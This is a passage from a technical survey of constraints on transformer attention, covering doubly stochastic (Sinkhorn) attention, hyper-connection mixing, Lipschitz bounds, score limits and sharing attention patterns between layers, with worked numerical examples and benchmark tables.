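Trained models use only part of the available rank. In three models with d = 64, on texts of 256 tokens, Lee found that 20 singular-value components captured 98% of the variance in the centred scores, while the 20 largest entries in each row captured only 54%. Even a good approximation of the scores can distort the attention pattern, because an error of 1 in a score changes that token's weight relative to the others by a factor of 2.7.

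Without a mask or position information, attention also has a reordering symmetry, meaning that shuffling the tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way. *Topos Theory for Generative AI and LLMs* (2025) writes this as f(XP) = f(X)P, where the columns of X are the tokens and P shuffles them. The symmetry holds because each score depends only on the contents of two tokens, and the softmax total and the output are sums, whose order does not matter. In such a model, "dog" would get the same vector in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". A causal mask breaks the symmetry even without position codes, because the first token can attend only to itself.

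The alternatives to plain softmax give up different guarantees:

| Attention rule | Rows sum to one | Output always inside the hull | Adding a constant to a row of scores has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Softmax with an added constant in the denominator | No | No | No |
| Sigmoid | No | No | No |
| Softmax with an output gate | Yes | No | Yes |

Liu and colleagues chose the gate because it keeps each row of the pattern a proper distribution.

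### Regularities in trained models

Lee also looked for properties that trained models share without any guarantee. The study covers 16 models from seven families, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on five texts at five lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Its main finding concerns key incoherence, which measures how unequal the lengths of a head's keys are. For n tokens:

key incoherence = n × (largest squared key length) / (sum of all squared key lengths)

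This ratio is 1 if all n keys are equally long and n if all but one have length zero. For example, keys of length 2, 2, 2 and 3 give 4 × 9/21, or about 1.7, where 9 is the largest squared length and 21 is the sum of the squared lengths. The average over 5,888 heads was 1.5, and the family averages ranged only from 1.37 to 1.74.

Lee attributes such regularities to training in the introduction, but also reports that randomly initialised models have a key incoherence of about 1.5. Normalisation gives all token vectors similar lengths, and a random key matrix does not favour any position. The agreement between models therefore shows only that training does not destroy a property they started with.

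Key incoherence also reveals little about attention patterns. Multiplying the first entry of every key by 3 and dividing the first entry of every query by 3 leaves all scores the same. But this changes the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (3, 0) and (0, 1), which raises their key incoherence from 1 to 1.8.

Lee suggests that values above 5 could warn of heads that collapse onto fixed targets during training. This test would miss most attention sinks, which are fixed targets, because a sink's key can be short, as in LLaMA3-8B, and still score highly. In Lee's plot of a head in LLaMA-3.2-1B, the first token has an average centred score of 6.1, which corresponds to about 450 times the geometric mean of the row's weights. Yet every LLaMA head in the study passed the test at that text length.

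Lee also claims that the main components of the scores spread over many tokens. Lee's index of spread is 1 for a perfectly even component, about 3 for a random one and n for a component on a single token. The measured values lay between 2.85 and 3.63, again close to random. Lee's proof gives an upper limit that shrinks to zero as texts grow, which is impossible because the index cannot fall below 1. The error comes from an extra division by n. Without it, the limit is about a billion or more for typical heads, which is too high to be useful, so only the measurements support the claim.

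Symmetry in the query-key weights is better evidence of learning, because random weights do not have it. A head's score for tokens i and j is xᵢᵀWxⱼ, up to scaling, where W combines the query and key matrices. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager et al., 2025) derives how training changes W. When the model uses token j to predict token i, training adds a multiple of xᵢxⱼᵀ, the matrix of products of each entry of xᵢ with each entry of xⱼ.

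A model such as BERT trains on the full context, so it uses each token in a pair to predict the other. Training therefore adds xᵢxⱼᵀ and xⱼxᵢᵀ to W in roughly equal amounts, and their sum is symmetric. A next-token model uses only earlier tokens to predict later ones. Saponati and colleagues proved that this tends to give W more columns with large norms than rows with large norms, a property they call directionality.

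To measure symmetry, they split W into a symmetric part, (W + Wᵀ)/2, and a skew-symmetric part, (W − Wᵀ)/2, and compared the sums of their squared entries. If W has the rows (0, 3) and (1, 0), the sums are 8 and 2, so W is mostly symmetric. In a large random matrix, the two sums are about equal.

Full-context models had more symmetric weights, and next-token models had more directional ones. The difference appeared across many model families, including BERT, GPT, LLaMA3 and Mistral, and in models for images and audio. In 12-layer models the researchers trained, symmetry and directionality both started near zero and developed during training. One limitation is that W alone does not determine the scores in models with rotary embeddings, because a rotation that depends on distance comes between the queries and the keys.

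The finding in *The underlying structures of self-attention* concerns weights, although the paper's lay summary describes symmetric attention patterns. Attention can be asymmetric even when the scores are symmetric, because each row is divided by its own total. Suppose there are three tokens and no mask. Token a has a score of 1.95 with b and with c in both directions, and all other scores are 0. The exponentials are about 7 and 1, so a gives b 7/15 of its attention, or 0.47, while b gives a 7/9, or 0.78.

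Saponati and colleagues also tried symmetry as a very soft constraint. They initialized full-context models with a symmetric W, then trained them as usual. A four-layer model on Wikipedia needed 73% fewer passes through the data to match the ordinary model's final loss. The reduction was 20% with 12 layers, and there was none on a collection of online comments. The matrices lost symmetry during training but stayed more symmetric than randomly initialized ones.

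### Attention as a directed graph

A constraint on which tokens may attend to which is easiest to state as a directed graph. Each token is a point, and an arrow runs from a to b if b attends to a. *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (2022) builds such graphs from real attention patterns by keeping only the weights above a threshold. It then counts arrows, cycles and connected groups, and measures how far each pattern is from templates such as "attend to the previous token".

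Without the threshold, all causal patterns of the same length would have the same graph, because softmax gives every visible token some weight. If "sat" gives "cat" a weight of 0.1 in "The cat sat", a threshold of 0.05 keeps the arrow between them and a threshold of 0.15 removes it.

*On Transformer Dynamics* (Latifi Jebelli, 2026) calculates the resources needed to build a given graph. These depend on bicliques, blocks in which every token of one group sends an arrow to every token of another. The biclique cover number is the smallest number of bicliques that together contain all the graph's arrows and no others. Each biclique needs one hub, which corresponds roughly to one direction in the space of queries and keys. The senders have keys and the receivers have queries along that direction, so every sender matches every receiver.

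If tokens 1 and 2 each have arrows to both tokens 3 and 4, the four arrows form a single biclique, so one hub is enough. Tokens 1 and 2 get a key of 1, tokens 3 and 4 get a query of 1, and all other keys and queries are 0.

The chain 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 is sparser than the block, but it needs three hubs, one for each arrow, because no two arrows can share a hub. A biclique with 1 → 2 and 2 → 3 would also have to contain 1 → 3, which is not in the graph. Similarly, combining 1 → 2 with 3 → 4 would add 1 → 4, and combining 2 → 3 with 3 → 4 would add 2 → 4.

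The graph also determines how many attention functions (roughly, heads) the construction needs. Two hubs can belong to the same function unless they share a sender or a receiver. If the key matrix were fixed to the identity, hubs could no longer be shared in this way, and the number of functions would rise to the largest number of arrows entering or leaving any one token.

| Graph | Arrows | Hubs | Functions | Functions with a fixed key matrix |
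|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 → 3 and 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

These dimension counts apply to one particular construction, and Latifi Jebelli notes that standard transformers fit it only by analogy. In principle, softmax attention can build a chain of 1,000 tokens in two dimensions, while the hub construction needs 999. If the keys sit at successive angles around a circle and each token's query points at the previous token's key, the previous token always has the highest score. If the vectors have large enough norms, it also gets nearly all the attention. A high biclique cover number therefore does not prove that a head cannot produce a pattern.

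*On the Capacity of Self-Attention* (2025) studies how many relations between items a single attention layer can recover. When there are more items than residual stream dimensions, their relations interfere with each other. Splitting the same total query-key width among many small heads reduced this interference, so the layer could recover more relations. In single-layer experiments, performance changed sharply near the predicted capacity.

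Having few connections between tokens doesn't necessarily limit what a model can compute in principle. Latifi Jebelli cites a 2020 proof by Yun and colleagues that transformers can remain universal approximators even when the number of connections per layer grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The proof applies only if the connections let information travel between all the tokens over several layers.

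### Diagrams from category theory

Category theory is a branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine. Its diagrams can describe a network as boxes (functions) joined by wires (the data passed between them). Several groups have applied it to attention, but this has produced few testable predictions about attention patterns so far.

*Self-Attention as a Parametric Endofunctor* (O'Neill, 2025) covers only the linear parts of attention and leaves softmax and normalisation to later work. Its theorems concern the step that computes queries, keys and values for each token separately. They omit the step in which tokens exchange information, so this version cannot express the rule that each row of attention weights sums to one.

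The diagrams in *On the Anatomy of Attention* (Khatri, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2024) do include nonlinear functions. The researchers identified components that recur in different forms of attention and combined up to five of them in every possible way. Removing redundant designs left 14 distinct mechanisms, including the original one from 2017. The choice of mechanism did not seem to affect performance on the task they tested. Such experiments are rare in this literature, but one task is too few to conclude that the structure of attention never matters.

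*Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (Abbott and Zardini, 2026) presents a notation that can describe the whole of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. The notation records which dimension of a table an operation works along. Constraints on attention need this distinction because softmax along the rows fixes the total attention each token gives, while softmax along the columns would fix the total it receives. The main benefits Abbott and Zardini describe are automatic code generation and faster computation on parallel hardware.

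Gauderis and colleagues also use category theory. Their framework requires two explanations of a component to agree, one based on its place in the network's structure and one based on the function it computes. This would catch, for example, a head that is labeled a "previous-token head" but does something else. The framework sets a standard for explanations of attention, but it does not predict the patterns themselves.

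### From one layer to the whole model

A rule that holds in every layer may not hold for the layers combined. Suppose every head can attend only to the current token and the three before it, a window of four tokens. In the first layer, token 10 draws on tokens 7 to 10. In the second, it can read from token 7, which already contains information from token 4. After the third, it can contain information from token 1, nine positions back. In general, L layers with a window of w tokens reach L × (w − 1) positions back.

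Much of the rollout weight can fall on tokens outside the window. If token 10 and all the tokens it reads from spread their attention evenly over their windows, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally weighted paths through the three layers. Of these, 44 lead to a token more than three positions back, which is 69% of the weight. If the residual path carries half the weight in each layer, the share is 23%.

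Other rules still hold when layers are combined. The rows of the rollout sum to one, and a token cannot draw on a later one, however many causally masked layers are stacked. But the hull property can fail within a single complete layer, because the output projection, the residual stream and the feed-forward network can all move a token's vector outside the hull of the values.

The window sets an exact limit for the whole model, but a looser one than for a single layer. Feed-forward networks work on each token separately, so after three layers, changing a token ten positions back cannot affect the current token's stream, whatever the weights. A designer who wants the output of a three-layer model to depend on only four tokens has to divide the three steps back among the layers, for instance by giving each layer a window of two tokens.

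## Constraining the attention matrix: column sums, smoothness and entropy

Softmax fixes the total attention each token gives, but not the total it receives. In "The cat sat", the column for "The" sums to 2.5 and the column for "sat" to 0.2. Some researchers have tried to make these totals more even by also fixing the column sums. Others limit how much attention can change when its input changes slightly, or how large the attention scores can grow.

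### Making every column sum to one

A row-stochastic matrix whose columns also sum to one is doubly stochastic. *Sinkformers* (Sander, Ablin and colleagues, 2021) makes attention patterns doubly stochastic with Sinkhorn's algorithm, a method from 1964 that divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeats. *Sparse Sinkhorn Attention* (2020) had already used the algorithm in transformers, but to learn how to reorder the input.

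Suppose two tokens can both see each other. The exponentials of their scores are 9 and 1 in the first row, and 4 and 4 in the second:

| Step | First row | Second row | Row sums | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9, 1 | 4, 4 | 10, 8 | 13, 5 |
| Divide rows | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1, 1 | 1.40, 0.60 |
| Divide columns | 0.64, 0.17 | 0.36, 0.83 | 0.81, 1.19 | 1, 1 |
| Divide rows | 0.79, 0.21 | 0.30, 0.70 | 1, 1 | 1.09, 0.91 |
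| Divide columns | 0.73, 0.23 | 0.27, 0.77 | 0.95, 1.05 | 1, 1 |
| Divide rows | 0.76, 0.24 | 0.26, 0.74 | 1, 1 | 1.02, 0.98 |
| Limit | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The first division gives exactly the softmax pattern, so an ordinary transformer is a Sinkformer that stops after one step. Sander and colleagues found that three to five iterations are usually enough. Training takes about as long as in an ordinary transformer, because the iterations are a small part of the total computation.

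They describe the aim as democratic, in that every token takes part. Each token receives total attention of exactly one, so no token is ignored or dominates the others. The sink score, which is the mean of a column, becomes 1/t for every token in a text of t tokens, so no head can reach the 0.3 threshold on a text of four or more tokens. An idle head can also no longer direct the attention from every row to the same token.

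The rule doesn't force tokens to mix, because a token can receive its whole total from itself, as in the identity matrix, which is doubly stochastic. It doesn't guarantee high entropy either, because any permutation matrix, in which each token attends to only one token (possibly itself), is also doubly stochastic. In the example, the entropy of the first row rises from 0.33 to 0.56, but that of the second falls from 0.69 to 0.56.

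Sander and colleagues motivated the rule by observing that, during ordinary training, most column sums moved close to one in a vision transformer, a translation model and a model for 3D shapes. In causal language models, column sums move away from one because sinks multiply during training. The Sinkformer was significantly more accurate than the ordinary model at classifying 3D shapes, and also did better on film reviews, translation and images.

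Sinkhorn's algorithm needs the full table of scores, which has a million entries for 1,000 tokens. *LOTFormer* (Shahbazi, Thrash and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by routing attention through a small set of learned reference points, called pivots. Each query spreads its attention over the pivots, and each pivot spreads what it receives over the keys. With 32 pivots, the algorithm runs on two tables of 32,000 entries each, and the combined pattern is still doubly stochastic. On ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, this raised the accuracy of a small vision transformer (DeiT-Tiny) from 72.2% to 74.8%, and of a larger one (DeiT-Small) from 79.8% to 80.1%. The pivots also limit the pattern's rank to 32, so the constraint on column sums may not be responsible for all of the gain.

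Equal column sums work badly for some tokens. Vision transformers often have a [CLS] token that gathers information from the whole image for the classifier. If the attention pattern comes close to a permutation, [CLS] reads from only one patch. Shahbazi and colleagues found that requiring equal column sums made [CLS] worse at gathering information, so they used ordinary softmax for [CLS] and applied the constraint only among the image patches.

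### Whether the rule slows rank collapse

Sinks would speed up rank collapse, so equal column sums might keep tokens distinct for longer. Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard tested this in *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026), in theory and in small trained models.

Their theorem concerns networks with only attention layers, and measures the spread of the tokens around their average vector. For one head in one layer:

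spread after ≤ λβ/√(nd) × (spread before)³

Here n is the number of tokens, d is the length of the queries, β limits the size of the learned matrices, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λβ is 1, n is 100 and d is 64, the factor in front of the cube is 1/80. A spread of 2 falls to at most 0.1 after one layer and to about 0.00001 after two. The collapse is still doubly exponential in depth, and the cube arises for the same reason as under softmax.

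The proof assumes that scores are much smaller than 1 and drops higher-order terms, so every attention weight is 1/n plus a small correction proportional to the scores. The theorem therefore covers nearly uniform attention, which erases most differences between tokens under any normalisation. It provides little information about the sharp patterns of trained heads. It also can't show which normalisation collapses faster, because it gives only an upper bound, and the bound for softmax has the same form.

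For the experiments, Lapenna and colleagues trained a text model to sort news articles into four topics and vision transformers to recognise handwritten digits and to tell cats from dogs. Each model had a softmax and a Sinkhorn version. They then multiplied attention matrices from randomly chosen heads in successive layers and divided the product's second-largest singular value by its largest. This ratio is zero when the product has rank 1. They sampled 100 products at each depth and averaged the results over the first eight layers:

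| Task | Products in which Sinkhorn preserved rank better |
|---|---|
| News topics | 98.6% |
| Cats and dogs | 78.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 65.5% |

If the normalisation made no difference, the figure would be about 50%. The advantage mostly disappeared when Lapenna and colleagues looked at the attention layers' outputs instead of the patterns. Sinkhorn clearly kept these outputs more varied only in the news model, and the two versions were very similar on both image tasks. Without residual connections, rank collapsed almost at once with either normalisation.

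The advantage also disappeared for random matrices, so equal column sums are not enough to preserve rank. The benefit must depend on how the patterns in different layers of a trained model combine. Lapenna and colleagues leave the explanation open.

### Why next-token models cannot use the rule

None of these classifiers has a causal mask. With one, the only doubly stochastic pattern is the identity:

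1. The first token can attend only to itself, so it gives itself a weight of 1.
2. That weight uses up the first column's total, so no later token can attend to the first.
3. The second token can then attend only to itself, and the same argument applies to each token after it.

A head with this pattern moves no information between tokens. Shahbazi and colleagues describe this incompatibility as a limitation of all doubly stochastic attention, not just their own version.

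Stopping Sinkhorn's algorithm early doesn't solve the problem, because the number of rounds only determines how much of the original attention remains. Suppose the second of two tokens starts by splitting its attention evenly between them. Its weight on the first token falls from 1/2 to 1/4 after one round of column and row division, 1/6 after two and 1/8 after three. After 20 rounds it is about 0.02.

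A causal model could still be trained with unequal target column sums. The first m tokens can attend only to one another, so their column sums always add up to at least m. For example, if each of three tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and any earlier tokens, the column sums are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. A workable rule would therefore have to give early tokens larger column sums, and its designer would have to decide how much larger.

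### The same rule between residual streams

The rule works in causal language models when it governs something other than attention between tokens. Hyper-connections replace each token's single residual stream with several parallel ones, usually four. Every layer reads a weighted combination of the streams, writes its output back to them, and mixes them with a small matrix H:

new streams = H × old streams + layer output, shared out among the streams

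All the streams belong to the same token, so no mask applies and H can be any doubly stochastic matrix.

*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), from DeepSeek, introduced this constraint because unconstrained mixing made training unstable. The mixing matrices multiply together across layers. In an unconstrained model with 27 billion parameters, the largest row or column sum of the product reached nearly 3,000, and the loss jumped at around step 12,000. A product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so its row and column sums should stay at one.

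In practice, Xie and colleagues run 20 rounds of Sinkhorn's algorithm, ending by dividing each row by its sum. This makes the row sums exact but leaves the column sums slightly off, and the errors build up across layers to a maximum of about 1.6. With four streams, the method adds 6.7% to training time.

| 27-billion-parameter model | Reasoning (BBH) | Reading (DROP) | Maths (MATH) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
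|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stream | 43.8 | 47.0 | 22.0 | 59.0 |
| Four streams, unconstrained | 48.9 | 51.6 | 26.4 | 63.0 |
| Four streams, doubly stochastic | 51.0 | 53.9 | 26.0 | 63.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from the extra streams. The constraint adds at most 2.3 points on these tests and slightly lowers the maths score, so its main benefit is stability. DeepSeek has since used the same method, still with 20 rounds, in the 1.6-trillion-parameter model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

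The constraint has a drawback that resembles rank collapse. Suppose two streams hold the values 10 and 2, and every layer mixes them with the matrix from the Sinkhorn example (0.75 and 0.25 in the first row, 0.25 and 0.75 in the second). The values become 8 and 4, then 7 and 5, then 6.5 and 5.5. Their mean stays at 6, while their difference halves in each layer.

Li, Sha and Yang (2026), in *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, proved that this happens in general. The mean of the streams behaves exactly like an ordinary residual stream. Each layer multiplies the differences by at most σ₂, the second-largest singular value of H, which satisfies:

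σ₂ ≤ 1 − n × (smallest entry of H), for n streams

With four streams and no mixing-matrix entry below 0.02, less than 10% of a difference between streams remains after 30 layers. This fits the trained 27-billion-parameter model, where the combined mixing matrices for 30 or more layers had entries between about 0.17 and 0.35, not far from the 0.25 of an even mix. Layers keep writing new differences, so the extra streams act as a short-term memory of what recent layers wrote.

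Permutation matrices are the only doubly stochastic matrices that preserve every difference, and Sinkhorn's algorithm is slowest near them. Li and colleagues note that close to the limit, each round multiplies the error by σ₂². In the two-by-two example, σ₂ is 0.5, and the error in the column sums does shrink about fourfold per round, from 0.40 to 0.09 to 0.02. With σ₂ at 0.99, about two thirds of the error would remain after 20 rounds, so the matrices that preserve differences longest are also the ones that 20 rounds normalise least accurately.

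Two alternatives avoid the iterations and make the sums exact. In *mHC-lite*, Yang and Gao (2026) build H as a weighted average of permutation matrices and report that it performs at least as well as the original method. The number of permutations grows quickly, from 24 for four streams to 40,320 for eight. In *go-mHC*, Dandachi and Diggs-Galligan (2026) start from an orthogonal matrix, whose rows and columns have length 1, so the squared entries in each row and column sum to 1. For example, squaring the entries of a 30-degree rotation gives 0.75 and 0.25. Their full method averages such squares over small blocks to reach more of the possible matrices. They tested it in a language model with 30 million parameters.

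### Limiting sensitivity to the input

A different kind of constraint limits how much a model's output can change when its input changes slightly. A function f has a Lipschitz bound K if, for every pair of inputs x and y:

distance between f(x) and f(y) ≤ K × distance between x and y

A small K guarantees that small changes to the input have small effects on the output. The bounds multiply when functions are applied in sequence, so ten layers with a bound of 2 each have a combined bound of 1,024.

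Standard attention has no such bound that holds for all inputs, as Kim and colleagues proved in 2021. A small example shows why. Let a token with the single entry x attend to two others with entries s and −s, and let queries, keys and values equal the entries themselves. The scores are xs and −xs, and the output works out to:

output = s × tanh(xs)

Near x = 0, the output changes s² times as fast as x, or a million times as fast when s = 1,000. Since s can be arbitrarily large, no single K is large enough for every s.

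Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained language models with a bound that held throughout training. They made three main changes:

- They divided the dot products of queries and keys by d instead of √d. If the entries of a query and a key have a typical size of 1, their dot product can be as large as d, so the score can't exceed 1.
- In a network of N layers, they replaced "old stream + layer output" with a weighted average that gives the layer output a share of 1/N. In the usual sum, a layer with a bound of 1 can still double the total bound.
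- After every training step, they limited how far each weight matrix could stretch a vector.

They also removed the usual normalisation layers. The largest models had 145 million parameters and trained on web text:

| Limit on stretching | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
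| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (standard model) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model with a useful bound predicts far worse than the standard one. Another model matches the standard one, but it needed four times as much training text and its bound is too large to be useful. Newhouse and colleagues point out that the true sensitivity may be much lower than the bound, which combines the worst case of every layer. The small activations support this. On a small collection of Shakespeare's works, a model with a bound below 2 reached a lower loss than a public baseline, though the baseline may have been poorly tuned.

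Some of the lost accuracy may come from the attention patterns. If every score lies between −1 and 1, one token's weight can be at most e², or about 7.4, times another's. Over 1,000 tokens, no token could receive more than about 0.7% of a row's total weight, so such a head could not copy a name from one particular position. Newhouse and colleagues could also adjust the scale of the scores, but a larger scale raises the bound.

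The weight limits did help with stability. The same architecture without them failed to train at all.

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, show that a strict bound is less restrictive in principle than these results suggest. Each of their attention layers subtracts a multiple of the attention output from the token:

new x = x − η × (attention output)

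The value matrix must equal the combined query-key matrix. Each layer is then a step downhill on a convex function, and a short enough step can't push two tokens further apart. In the example with s and −s, the step is short enough if η ≤ 2/s². The attention output changes at most s² times as fast as x, so η times the output changes at most twice as fast as x. The new x therefore changes between −1 and 1 times as fast as the old x.

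Furuya and colleagues proved that these transformers can approximate any function with a bound of 1 for the querying token and a finite bound for the context, as long as all token vectors stay within a fixed region. The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of tokens, but it treats the context as an unordered collection, so it doesn't cover a causal mask. The proof also doesn't show that training would find a good approximation, or that a network of practical size could represent one.

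### Keeping attention from becoming too concentrated

Attention can also become too sharp. Lapenna and colleagues credit Zhai and colleagues (2023) with showing that row entropy can fall during training until each token attends to only a few others, and that this entropy collapse makes training unstable. A common remedy is to raise the softmax temperature, that is, to divide all scores by a larger number.

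Sharp attention patterns are hard to correct during training. An attention weight a changes with its token's score at a rate of a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when a is 0.999.

The most direct protection is a limit on the scores. If every score in a row lies between −m and m, the most attention that one token can receive is:

largest weight = e²ᵐ/(e²ᵐ + n − 1), for n visible tokens

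| Limit m | Largest weight among 1,000 tokens | Largest weight among 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 29% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% |
| 8 | 99.99% | 90% |

Query-key normalisation sets such a limit by rescaling every query and key, usually to length √d, before taking their dot product. The dot product is then at most d, and after division by √d the score is at most √d, unless learned multipliers raise it. For d = 64 the limit is 8, which still lets a head put almost all its attention on one of 1,000 tokens, so normalisation does little to keep attention spread out in this case. A fixed limit becomes stricter as texts get longer, because each row's attention is divided among more tokens.

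Other methods act on the weights. Newhouse and colleagues cite MuonClip, which limits the query and key matrices directly and which Moonshot used to train a trillion-parameter model. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the clipping step, QK-Clip, was unnecessary because the model normalises its queries and keys, and says that this prevents exploding scores and "may improve training stability". The model shows that normalisation works at a very large scale, but not how training would have gone without it.

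In DeepSeek-V4, normalising the keys also fixes the typical size of the values, because the model compresses groups of tokens into single entries that each serve as both key and value. A compressed entry therefore can't easily become a sink with a value near zero, but the model gives each head a learned sink bias that serves the same purpose.

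## Sharing one attention pattern between layers or replacing it with a fixed one

Neighbouring layers often have similar attention patterns, so a model might save work by computing a pattern once and using it in several layers. As a constraint, this means:

pattern of head h in layer l + 1 = pattern of head π(h) in layer l

Here π assigns each head in the later layer a head to copy, since head numbers are arbitrary. The later layer then needs no queries, keys or softmax, but it still computes its own values, so it can move different content from the same positions. Copying the pattern also saves memory during generation, when a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache, because the later layer has no keys to store.

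If a layer copies its attention pattern from layer l, that pattern cannot depend on what layer l writes to the residual stream. For example, an induction head's pattern relies on the output of a previous-token head, so the induction head cannot copy its pattern from the layer that contains that head.

### How similar the patterns are

Mu and colleagues found that, when they averaged over heads, the divergence between adjacent layers was less than 0.05, not much lower than the typical value of around 0.05 for all pairs of layers. They also found that the same layers resemble each other whatever the input. In LLaMA3-8B, the fifth and sixth layers were always alike and the first differed from the rest, on both short everyday questions and long maths prompts.

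*Beyond KV Caching* (Liao and Vargas, 2024) used cosine similarity to compare attention patterns between layers in six models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The layers fell into four groups: layers 0 and 1 (counting from 0), layers 2 to about 5, the remaining layers before the last, and the last layer. Patterns within the third group are highly similar, and in Baichuan 7B their similarity rose from 0.8 to 0.9 during training.

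The large group covers roughly the depths where most heads have attention sinks, and sinks alone can produce a high similarity score. Suppose a token gives 93% of its attention to the first token in two layers, and the other 7% to "cat" in one layer and "sat" in the other. The two rows of attention weights have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of only 0.07 × ln 2, or 0.049. Without the first token, the rows don't overlap at all, and the divergence is at its maximum of 0.69. Both studies compared full patterns, so their scores combine similarity in attention to sinks with similarity in attention to content.

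Nearby tokens add to the problem. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 69-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan, the first 16 tokens and the most recent 1,024 together received about 83% of the attention on texts of 8,192 tokens. Two layers can therefore send most of their attention to the same regions even if they attend to completely different distant tokens.

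Similar attention patterns also don't imply similar keys or values. *BellowsKV* (2026) reports that the keys of adjacent layers have a cosine similarity close to zero, as do the values, although the residual streams are similar. The patterns can still match because each attention score depends only on the dot product of a query and a key. For example, if the query and key are both (1, 0) in one layer and both (0, 1) in the next, the score is 1 in each layer, but the two keys have a cosine similarity of zero. Sharing keys between just two layers of a trained model raised perplexity significantly.

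In *DOCS*, Min and Wang (2025) point out that residual connections can make the residual streams at different layers look alike even when the layers' weights differ. They compared the weights directly and still found that neighbouring layers were similar, but their index matches each weight vector with the closest one in the other layer. Two layers can therefore get a high similarity score and still produce keys that differ entry by entry.

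### Copying patterns directly

The 2019 paper *Sharing Attention Weights for Fast Transformer* shared attention patterns between layers of translation models, which had to be trained from scratch with the sharing. In 2024, several groups tried to add sharing to already trained models.

Liao and Vargas used the simplest method. They computed the patterns in the first layer of a block and reused them in the rest of the block, matching heads by number. These are their results for Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers:

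| Layers sharing patterns | Maths (GSM8K) | Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| 15 to 18 | 1% | 53% | 30% |
| 19 to 22 | 37% | 58% | 62% |
| 23 to 26 | 46% | 60% | 62% |
| 27 to 30 | 45% | 61% | 62% |
| 23 to 30 | 33% | 60% | 61% |

All these layers belong to the large group with similar patterns, but sharing in layers 15 to 18 destroyed the model's ability to do maths. In the smaller Llama2-7B, sharing in layers 3 to 6 raised perplexity enormously. Fine-tuning only partly helped. With sharing in layers 23 to 30, a fine-tuned Llama2-7B nearly matched an ordinary fine-tuned version on sentence completion and knowledge, but solved only 8% of the maths problems, compared with 14% for the ordinary version.

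The deep layers' tolerance is weak evidence that their patterns are interchangeable. When Mu and colleagues replaced the patterns in pairs of adjacent layers with uniform attention, which ignores the text, this also did little damage in deep layers. Tolerance also depended on the task. To keep 90% of its performance, a model needed accurate patterns only in the shallow layers for simple everyday questions, in the first half of the layers for MMLU, and in most layers for maths.

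### Realigning heads and adding a correction

Mu and colleagues' own method, LISA, handles mismatched heads and small differences between layers. A layer that uses it computes its pattern in three steps:

1. It computes rough scores from very short queries and keys, with 20 entries each instead of 128.
2. For each pair of tokens, a small network combines these rough scores with the previous layer's scores from all heads. If its weights were only zeros and ones, the network could simply reorder the heads, but in general it blends them.
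3. It applies softmax to the combined scores.

The researchers trained only the new parts, which for 17 layers of LLaMA3-8B amount to 0.7% of the model's parameters. The training used 4.2 billion tokens and rewarded both accurate text prediction and scores close to the original ones. This table gives the average share of the original performance that remained on 12 benchmarks:

| Layers changed, out of 32 | Direct copying | LISA |
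|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | not tested |
| 17 | 51% | 97% |
| 21 | 35% | 93% |
| 27 | 35% | 89% |

Accuracy fell more in maths than on average, from 52% to 46% with 17 layers changed and to 32% with 27. The model generated tokens 10% faster with 17 layers changed and 19.5% faster with 27. LISA also no longer constrains layers to share one pattern, since the rough scores let every layer depart from the pattern it inherits.

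Exact sharing may work better when a model is trained with it from the start. Mu and colleagues trained 12-layer models with 164 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, and sharing patterns directly in two thirds of the layers caused no loss in performance. One result at this small scale is not enough evidence that a large model would adapt as well.

### Copying, then distilling

*EchoAtt* (Rajabzadeh, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) kept exact sharing and retrained the whole model around it. It left the first and last few layers of TinyLLaMA, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, unchanged and divided the inner layers into blocks, with all the layers in a block sharing one set of queries and keys. The modified model was first trained to match the original's output at the end of each block, its probabilities for the next token, and its most likely next token, a process known as distillation. It was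 then trained on text in the ordinary way.

| Share of layers with shared attention | Faster generation | Average on six benchmarks | Average without XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 40.2 | 39.9 |
| 23% | 9% | 41.6 | 39.3 |
| 41% | 15% | 41.6 | 39.2 |
| 77% | 42% | 38.4 | 36.2 |

Rajabzadeh and colleagues report that moderate sharing improved the model, possibly because having fewer parameters acts as regularisation. But the whole gain comes from XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Without XNLI, every shared version scores below the original. Extra training may explain the XNLI result. The researchers trained an unshared model further as a control but left XNLI out of that comparison.

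### Borrowing patterns from a smaller model

*IAM* (Zhao, Li and Zhao, 2025) applies the same constraint across two models, using a small model's attention patterns in a large one. Both models process the start of the text, and the method pairs each head in the large model with the most similar head in the small model, measured by cosine similarity. After that, chosen layers of the large model use the small model's patterns and compute only their own values.

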